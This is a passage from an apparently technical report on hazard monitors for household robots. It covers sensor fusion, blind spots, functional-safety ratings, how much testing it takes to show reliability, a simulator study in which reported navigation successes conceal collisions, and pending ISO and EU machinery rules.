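| Any two of three sensors do | 0.7% | 1.5% | 0.1% |

Requiring both sensors to agree almost eliminates false alarms, but it misses nearly twice as many hazards as a single sensor would. A monitor could slow the robot when either sensor detects a hazard, and require both to agree only before a hard stop that might spill boiling water.

Averaging is useful when two sensors measure the same quantity. *The Composite Visual-Laser Navigation Method Applied in Indoor Poultry Farming Environments* (2025) describes a robot that estimates its heading from both a camera and a laser, giving more weight to whichever seems more reliable. On a waterlogged stretch, the camera gave an angle of 3.50 degrees with a weight of 0.84 and the laser gave 2.64 degrees with a weight of 0.16, which combined to 3.36 degrees. The typical error of the combined estimate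 there was 77 percent lower than that of the laser alone. In strong light, which interfered with the camera, the combined error was 90 percent lower than that of the camera alone.

Averaging distance readings is dangerous when one sensor misses an obstacle. If ultrasound detects a glass door at 0.5 metres and lidar measures 4 metres to the wall behind it, the average of 2.25 metres matches neither the door nor the wall. The monitor should use the nearer reading unless there is good evidence that this reading is wrong.

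Combining both sensors' images in one model does not guarantee better results either. Yeghiyan and colleagues also trained a spill detector on colour and thermal images placed side by side. It was right on every test image but only 60 percent of the time in live tests. The detectors that used only one type of image were right every time in the live tests.

### Unseen space

A robot's map should distinguish free space from space that no sensor has checked. In *Hybrid Aerial-Ground Vehicle Autonomy in GPS-denied Environments* (2024), a vehicle's lidar could not measure anything closer than about 50 centimetres. When an obstacle came closer, the collision-avoidance software reported that the path ahead was still available. The laser-based shield described earlier similarly recorded a missing reading as 3 metres of clear floor.

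A safer map marks a cell as free only if a sensor's beam has passed through it and returned from something beyond. It treats every other cell as occupied and retains obstacles that have entered a sensor's blind spot.

Glass and mirrors can mislead a monitor that treats any space a beam has crossed as free. If the beam passes through a pane and returns from the wall behind it, the monitor marks the pane as free space. A mirror can add a nonexistent room to the map. To correct the map, the monitor needs another kind of sensor, or software that recognises the frame around the glass or mirror.

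The robot should not move any part of its body into space it cannot see, and it must allow for people coming out of that space. The cautious approach is to assume that someone is standing at the nearest hidden point and may walk towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second. The arm in the earlier separation example would then have to slow to 0.65 metres per second when it is 0.8 metres from an open doorway. A furnished flat has hidden spaces almost everywhere, so the robot would often have to move slowly. Taking corners wide would help because the robot would see the hidden area sooner.

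### Deciding what is enough

A robot cannot sense every hazard, so its designers have to choose which ones to cover. A reasonable minimum is every hazard that the robot could cause or make worse in the places where it is allowed to work. A robot that carries cups around a flat does not need to search for gas leaks, and a fixed gas alarm would do that better. A robot that lights the stove does need leak detection, though the same alarm could provide it by sending the robot a signal.

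For each item on the list, designers can then fit a suitable sensor, change the home or rule out certain homes. For a glass door, they could add ultrasound, ask the owner to put a strip of tape across it at the lidar's height, or exclude homes with glass doors. The tape recreates a small part of what a factory cell supplies, but it protects the robot only while it stays on the door.

Limits on where a robot may be used need to be measurable. *Silicon Language* (2026) describes a robot that was following a person down a slope when its estimate of the ground tilted. The software removed the person's lower body from the data along with the floor, no longer recognised the rest as a person, and brought the robot to a safe stop. The developers recorded a warning against using the same setting on robots that work on slopes steeper than about 8 degrees. A robot can check such a limit with a tilt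 sensor, but it has no equally simple way to enforce a rule such as "no children", since a visitor may bring a child.

ISO 10218 does not cover homes, so service robots outside industry fall under ISO 13482, according to DIN's *Robotics* (2024). A second edition, now in final draft as ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, will replace the 2014 edition. An earlier draft, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), sets no requirements for service robots in road traffic, so a delivery robot that crosses streets would need other rules. Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* and found that safety standards lag behind the technology.

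The monitor also has to detect when its sensors stop working properly. It can check that each sensor sends new data, that the camera image changes as the robot moves, and that the floor appears at the expected distance. It can also compare sensors whose views overlap. If a sensor fails, the monitor should treat any area that only that sensor covered as unseen and slow the robot accordingly.

In *Quadruped Obstacle Avoidance and Footstep Planning with Distributed Low-cost Time-of-Flight Sensors*, Caroleo, Mahamoodally and colleagues (2026) simulated a four-legged robot with eight small distance sensors to test how much sensor failures matter. The robot completed every run with all eight sensors and at least 95 percent of runs with two removed at random. With three removed, its success rate on the hardest course fell to 67.5 percent.

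Industrial certification covers some of these faults. Sonair's ADAR One is an ultrasonic sensor that covers the whole space in front of it instead of one horizontal plane. The Robot Report says it meets Performance Level d and SIL 2, two grades of reliability for safety equipment. New Equipment Digest's *Sonair's ADAR One Becomes First 3D Sensor Certified for Human-Robot Safety* puts the probability of a dangerous failure below 1.5 in 10 million per hour, or about one failure in 760 years of continuous use. That figure measures faults in the device, not the share of cables or toddlers that a working device fails to detect.

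### Cost, power and delay

Caroleo and colleagues fitted a robot with eight small distance sensors, each of which costs about 10 US dollars and draws 0.2 to 0.4 watts. A depth camera costs about 400 dollars and draws 2 to 4 watts. The eight sensors cost about 80 dollars in total, compared with 800 for the robot's two front cameras. The sensors also covered areas near the robot's feet that the cameras missed.

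With either set of sensors, the real robot completed all ten runs over railway sleepers and all ten on each of two staircases. But the cheap sensors gave less detail. On a medium-difficulty course between cardboard boxes, the robot's legs hit an obstacle 0.56 times per successful run with the cheap sensors and 0.1 times with the more expensive cameras. On the hardest course, the figures were 1.63 and 1.5, so even the cameras did not prevent contact in a tight space.

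Processing the data also takes time. *GlassGuard* needs about 0.74 seconds per image on a powerful laptop graphics processor, and a robot moving at 1 metre per second travels 74 centimetres in that time. Glass walls don't move, so this delay matters less than it would when detecting a person. Sonair states a response time of 112 milliseconds for its ultrasonic sensor. That delay alone would account for 0.29 metres of the required distance in the earlier separation example.

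*Stop to Decide* (2026) measured how a slow control loop affected a four-legged robot climbing steps onto a short platform. The robot detected the top when its body levelled out, and its distance sensors did not point at the far edge. It overshot the platform in 33 percent of runs at about 40 updates per second, in 40 percent at 30 updates and in 60 percent at 20 updates. Each figure comes from only 15 runs, but overshoots almost disappeared when the robot paused during each check. If a robot can stand still safely, pausing is a cheaper solution than a faster computer.

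### The privacy cost of sensing

Better sensing usually means recording more about the people in a home. The system that tried to recognise children had to detect their faces. Lidar produces a floor plan and can show when people come and go, though it cannot capture the text of a letter on a table. A thermal camera can show who is in bed, and some radar can detect breathing or movement behind a thin wall.

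The monitor rarely needs to keep this information. It can process images on the robot, extract the positions and types of nearby objects, and delete the images immediately. It can also rely more on sensors that collect less detail about people. Each of the small sensors on Caroleo and colleagues' robot measures only 64 distances at a time, which is enough to detect a leg but not to identify the person. A robot could use such sensors while it drives and switch on its camera only when it handles something hot or sharp.

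*Privacy-Preserving Map-Free Exploration for Confirming the Absence of a Radioactive Source* (2024) describes a robot that checks a room for radiation without building a map. It uses infrared sensors to avoid collisions and a radiation detector to search. In tests it reached the right conclusion both with and without a source in the room. However, because it stayed 10 centimetres from every obstacle, it had trouble remaining near a source long enough to confirm it. A household robot has a harder job because the sensors that best protect privacy cannot identify a kettle or a knife.

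## How can anyone show that a monitor is reliable enough?

Even if a robot has suitable sensors, its maker still needs evidence that the monitor will act when it should. Makers of industrial machinery produce such evidence through functional safety, the engineering of control systems that people rely on for protection. Engineers define a safety function, such as stopping a robot arm when someone comes too close, and estimate the hourly rate of failures that would leave people unprotected.

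### Dangerous failures per hour

Two international standards grade safety functions by this rate. ISO 13849, for machine controls, has five performance levels, from a to e. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). The table shows the ISO levels, as listed in Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)*, beside the IEC levels that cover the same rates for functions in frequent or continuous use.

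| ISO 13849 | IEC 61508 | Dangerous failures per million hours | One failure in |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | None | 10 to 100 | 1 to 11 years |
| b | SIL 1 | 3 to 10 | 11 to 38 years |
| c | SIL 1 | 1 to 3 | 38 to 114 years |
| d | SIL 2 | 0.1 to 1 | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | SIL 3 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| None | SIL 4 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

The last column assumes one machine running continuously. A thousand robots running all year would have about nine failures at a rate of one per million hours, even though that rate sounds negligible for a single robot.

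Engineers calculate these rates from the failure rates of the parts. A sensor circuit that fails dangerously once in 100 years on average has 1.14 dangerous failures per million hours, which gives level c. If an automatic self-test catches 90 percent of those faults and stops the robot in time, about 0.11 dangerous failures per million hours remain, which gives level d. iTeh Standards' *ISO/TR 13849-3:2026* (2026) describes a more precise calculation that models one or two channels, with and without diagnostics.

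The method suits a light curtain, a row of light beams between two posts. The curtain has a limited number of parts with known failure rates. Any opaque object wider than the gap between beams will interrupt one, which an engineer can check by pushing a rod of the right thickness through the curtain. The curtain will therefore detect a person as long as its parts work.

A neural network that detects people in camera images can miss someone even when none of its parts has failed. To compare its miss rate with the table, an engineer has to convert misses per encounter into misses per hour. If a household robot has to avoid someone ten times an hour, it must miss fewer than one in 10 million encounters to meet level d. The best street detector that Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested missed 5.6 percent of pedestrians.

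The camera takes many images, so a monitor that misses someone in one may still detect them in another. If the errors were independent, the chance of missing someone in six images in a row would be 0.056⁶, or about one in 32 million, which is good enough for level d. But a table that hides someone's legs in one image usually hides them in the next five, so six images may provide little more protection than one.

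The hourly rate also leaves out false alarms, so a monitor that never let the robot move would have an excellent rating. ISO 13849 addresses this indirectly. According to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), an overview from Germany's statutory accident insurers, the new edition requires designers to minimise people's motivation to defeat a safety function. An owner who can switch off a household robot's monitor has a strong motive to do so if false alarms interrupt every meal, so the evidence for the monitor should include its false alarm rate.

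### Working as built but missing the hazard

Broken parts and limits in what a detector can recognise require different evidence. A failure rate per hour describes a wire well, because a wire that worked yesterday can break today. A detector that cannot recognise a child under a blanket has had that weakness since it was made, and it will miss the child every time the same scene occurs. Self-tests won't reveal the weakness, because nothing is faulty. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, treats this problem separately from faults and calls it a functional insufficiency.

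The Uber crash in Tempe was a failure of this kind. The car's sensors detected Elaine Herzberg in time for it to stop, so more reliable sensors would not have saved her.

DGUV reports that the new edition of ISO 13849 requires a plan for avoiding systematic failures, which come from errors in specification, implementation or later modification. But its software section has no specific requirements for software that uses AI. ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, a technical report that offers guidance but sets no requirements, describes the risk factors and available methods for AI in safety functions. IBF Solutions, which sells machine-safety software, says the report provides the first basis for such functions.

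For a detector, the dangerous rate depends on which situations arise and how often it misses each one:

λ = f₁m₁ + f₂m₂ + …

Here f is the number of times per hour a situation occurs, and m is the fraction of those times the detector misses the hazard. If a robot meets a standing adult ten times an hour and misses one in a million, that contributes 10 misses per million hours. If it also meets a child under a blanket once every 1,000 hours and misses the child half the time, that contributes another 500. The rare situation causes 50 times as many misses as the common one, so a better detector for standing adults would barely change the total. The sum also omits any situation that nobody thought to list.

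### What failure-free testing can establish

If a robot collides with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of no collision in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest collision rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95 percent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The shielded robot that Corsi and colleagues tested had no collisions in 18 episodes. At 95 percent confidence, this result does not rule out a collision rate as high as 15 percent, or about one run in seven. For larger numbers of trials, the upper limit is approximately 3/n, where n is the number of trials, so 300 trials without a collision would still leave a rate of up to about 1 percent possible.

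It takes much less evidence to show that a monitor helps than to show that it is reliable enough. Without the shield, Corsi and colleagues' robot collided in 27.8 percent of episodes, which matches 5 out of 18. If the shield made no difference, all five collisions would fall among the unshielded episodes only about 2 percent of the time. A trial this small can give fairly good evidence that the shield prevents collisions, but almost none that collisions are rare when it is on.

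For a rate per hour, the chance of no failure in T hours is e^(−λT). Setting this to 5 percent gives

T = 3.0/λ

Engineers need about 3 million hours of testing without a dangerous failure to show, by testing alone, that a monitor has fewer than one such failure per million hours, the upper limit for level d. Running day and night, a single robot would take 342 years to reach that total, and a thousand robots would take 125 days. Level e requires ten times as long.

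Even a good monitor can easily fail such a test. A monitor whose true failure rate is half the limit has only a 22 percent chance of running for 3 million hours without a failure, and one whose rate is a tenth of the limit has a 74 percent chance. After a single failure the monitor can still pass, but the total required rises to about 4.7 million hours.

The hours also have to be relevant. Hours that a robot spends in an empty kitchen at night don't test the monitor. Engineers can save time by staging encounters. At ten encounters an hour, 3 million hours contain 30 million encounters, and a test rig that stages one every ten seconds would complete them in about nine and a half years. But the encounters would have to vary, because sending the same dummy past the same robot 30 million times would show only that the robot detects that dummy.

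Finally, the evidence applies only to the version tested. If a company retrains its detector every month, a fleet of a thousand robots collects at most about 0.7 million hours on each version. To combine hours from different versions, the company has to show that the changes did not make the detector worse in any dangerous situation, which is nearly the same problem as showing that the detector is reliable.

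### Proofs and deliberate faults

A proof can cover far more situations than a test, but only if its assumptions hold. AEGIS came with a proof that the gripper could not hit the obstacle, yet collisions still occurred in 31 percent of episodes. Engineers should test each of a proof's assumptions separately, such as those about the robot's braking distance and the size of the errors in its distance readings.

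Some assumptions are much easier to test than the absence of collisions because engineers can measure the margin by which they hold. Suppose the proof assumes that the robot stops within 0.50 metres. If engineers record only that fifty stops succeeded, the failure rate could still be as high as 6 percent. But if they measure the stopping distances and find that they average 0.45 metres and typically vary by 1 centimetre, the limit is five times the typical variation above the average, so failures are probably much rarer. That conclusion depends on how often the robot takes much longer than average to stop, and a wet floor would shift the whole distribution of distances.

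In fault injection, engineers unplug a sensor, cover a lens, freeze a camera image or delay a message, then check whether the monitor detects the fault and completes its fallback in time. Caroleo and colleagues ran a test of this sort when they removed distance sensors from their simulated robot.

Fault-injection results can be combined with known failure rates. If a monitor catches 299 out of 299 injected faults, engineers can be 95 percent confident that it catches at least 99 percent of such faults. The sensor circuit from the earlier example has 1.14 dangerous faults per million hours, so a monitor that catches 99 percent of them would miss about 0.011 per million hours. Establishing that figure by testing alone would take more than 260 million failure-free hours. The method works only if the injected faults resemble the ones that occur in practice, and it provides no evidence about whether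 a working camera will recognise a knife.

### Simulated runs that succeed despite collisions

Simulation is a quick way to collect operating hours. A thousand copies of a simulated robot, each running at ten times normal speed, would complete 3 million hours in under two weeks. These hours are useful only if the simulator contains the relevant hazards and records a dangerous event when one occurs.

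*Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, Luong and Le, 2026) examines how simulators score robots that follow spoken-style directions through a building, such as "go downstairs, turn left, and stop by the kitchen table". By the usual measure, a run succeeds if the robot stops within 3 metres of its destination, even if it hit furniture on the way. The usual simulator setting also lets a robot that drives into a wall slide along it and carry on.

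Researchers ran six published navigation models on 1,839 routes in scanned buildings, once letting the robot slide along walls and once with walls that stopped it. A run includes a collision if the simulator shortened at least one forward step because something blocked the robot.

| Model | Success, sliding | Successes with a collision, sliding | Success, no sliding | Successes with a collision, no sliding |
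|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniNav | 67.5% | 56.8% | 31.4% | 48.4% |
| ETP-R1 | 64.6% | 41.7% | 50.5% | 42.3% |
| ETPNav | 56.9% | 40.2% | 41.5% | 31.8% |
| StreamVLN | 56.0% | 38.5% | 27.7% | 17.6% |
| CMA | 30.2% | 40.9% | 12.1% | 23.3% |
| Seq2Seq | 22.1% | 41.5% | 10.4% | 20.9% |

With sliding, between 38.5 and 56.8 percent of successful runs included a collision. OmniNav had the highest success rate and the highest share of successes with a collision. On a second set of longer routes, 79.1 percent of ETP-R1's successful runs included a collision. The first collision typically came between a third of the way and halfway through the run, so the collisions were not just bumps at the destination.

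Turning off sliding lowered success rates by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points and put ETP-R1 ahead of OmniNav. Only three of the papers that Pham and colleagues surveyed stated whether sliding was on. How collisions were detected mattered as much. Some software infers a collision when the robot fails to move, so it misses most contacts in which the robot slides. This method would have detected collisions in 6.4 percent of ETP-R1's successes.

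Pham and colleagues then added a guard that fits the definition of a hazard monitor. It receives depth readings, the robot's position and the next movement, but not the instruction or the model's scores. It blocks a forward step if it would bring the robot within 5 centimetres of an obstacle, or if the robot has already tried the same step and got stuck. It then turns the robot towards clear space, moves it one step and returns control. To avoid trapping the robot, the guard lets some flagged steps through after blocking several, so it can't guarantee that the robot will avoid collisions.

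With sliding off, the guard removed 62 to 98 percent of collision steps across five models and raised success rates by 6.9 to 29.3 points, mostly by freeing stuck robots. With sliding on, it barely changed success rates across the four models tested but raised collision-free success by 4.1 to 12.4 points.

These gains look smaller by other measures. With sliding off, the guard often split one long push against a wall into several short contacts, so the number of separate collisions rose for three of the five models. For StreamVLN, the share of successful runs that included a collision rose from about 18 to 41 percent, because in many of the runs that the guard rescued, the robot had already hit something. A developer could accurately describe the same guard as removing 97 percent of StreamVLN's collision steps or as more than doubling the share of its successes that include a collision.

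Recognition again limited the guard's performance. When Pham and colleagues gave ETP-R1's guard a perfect map of where the robot could go, 61.3 percent of runs succeeded without a collision, compared with 39.2 percent when the guard used depth readings.

The benchmark does not measure how hard the robot hits anything and includes no moving people. Pham and colleagues also did not test the guard on a physical robot, so they can't say how dangerous these models would be in a home. But their results show that a success rate is no evidence of safety, and that a simulated collision rate means little unless its author defines a collision.

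### Staged deployment and a certified layer

Staged deployment limits the harm a robot can do while engineers still know little about its failure rate. They might begin with 20 slow robots among trained staff. If each robot worked eight hours a day for 100 days, and none failed dangerously in those 16,000 hours, the engineers could claim a rate of no more than one dangerous failure in about 5,300 hours. That rate is far too high for homes but may be acceptable where a failure would only bruise someone. If 500 robots worked eight hours a day for a year without a dangerous failure, the engineers could claim no more than one in about 490,000 hours, which is still short of level d.

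Developers can learn more from each stage if they record near misses as well as injuries. They can also run a new recogniser in the background, without letting it loosen any limits, and compare its outputs with what happened. This reveals false alarms quickly, but missed hazards take longer to find because someone has to notice them.

Demonstrations are poor evidence of reliability. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) points out that a polished demonstration reveals nothing about the rare, messy situations that determine whether a robot is safe. His article relies on a representative of iMerit, which sells training data and so has an interest in saying that robots need more of it, but the statistics also support his point.

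A developer also has less to prove if a simple certified layer sits beneath the learned one. Suppose a scanner and controller, certified to level d, keep an arm at least 0.3 metres from everything the scanner detects. A learned recogniser raises the clearance to 1.0 metre for hot kettles but misses one kettle in 20. If the recogniser can only tighten the limits, its mistakes can't weaken the 0.3-metre rule, and the developer can replace it without recertifying the lower layer.

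The certificate then covers only the 0.3-metre rule. The 1.0-metre rule still fails for one kettle in 20, and an accurate description of the robot would give both figures. Most semantic hazards, such as a soft toy on a stove, have no certified layer as a fallback.

### Where the rules stand

Robots that need power to stay upright do not yet have their own safety standard. MTA's *ISO/NP 25785-1*, which describes a proposed standard for them, explains that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, and ISO 13482 does not address industrial settings. The proposed standard, ISO 25785-1, would fill this gap for workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. In June 2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft, an early stage. Carole Franklin of the US trade association A3 expects publication around May 2028, according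 to ZDNet Korea.

Franklin identifies loss of power as a central concern. For most machines, cutting the power is the safe response to a fault, so a dead battery does little harm, but a humanoid that loses power falls over. Its fallback needs working motors, so their failure rate adds to that of the safety function. If the monitor has 0.1 dangerous failures per million hours and the balance system has 5, the combination has about 5.1, which lowers the safety function from level d to level b.

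The second edition of ISO 13482, which would cover household humanoids, reached the final-draft stage on 24 July 2025, according to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *ISO/FDIS 13482*. ISO still listed it at that stage in June 2026. The new edition bases its requirements on the conditions of physical contact between people and robots and adds information on functional safety.

In the European Union, binding law takes precedence over these standards. The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, and Intertek's *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out* confirms that changes to the EU's AI rules have not moved that date. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that need assessment by an independent body. Two of these are safety components that rely on machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", and machinery with such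 systems built in.

It is unclear whether "self-evolving" covers a network that stops learning before it leaves the factory, as most detectors do. The consultancy Cristal Standards (2025) says it does. That is only the firm's opinion, but a manufacturer that assumes such networks are not covered may have to arrange an assessment after its robot is finished. A monitor that uses only conventional calculations falls outside the category, which gives manufacturers another reason to build the certified layer that way.

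AI safety components in machines were due to come directly under the high-risk requirements of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* moved machinery out of that part of the Act. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, manufacturers should in principle no longer need a separate assessment under each law.

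Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* criticises the change, arguing that AI failures in machines can kill workers. The amended law requires protection consistent with the AI Act, so whether workers lose any protection depends on the detailed requirements the Commission writes. In the meantime, from January 2027, independent bodies will have to assess learned safety components without those requirements. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* notes that manufacturers can rely on standards written for the AI Act until machinery has its own. But those standards are late, which is one reason the European Union gives for postponing the Act's high-risk rules.

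A learned hazard monitor would almost certainly count as a safety component under the AI Act's revised definition, which covers any component intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. One example from the European Commission is detecting situations that may lead to physical harm. The definition also includes components whose failure would endanger people, so a VLA that moves a heavy arm might qualify.

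Manufacturers already advertise certificates under the older standards. Mantis Robotics says in *MR-1 Robot Arm Now Certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849* (2026) that all 47 safety functions of its fenceless industrial arm reach level d and that the testing firm SGS Fimko issued the certificate. If the company is right, each function should fail dangerously less than once in a million hours. The announcement gives no figure for how often the arm's sensors miss a person when they are working properly. It also presents the technology as a step towards robots in homes, where ISO 10218 does not apply.
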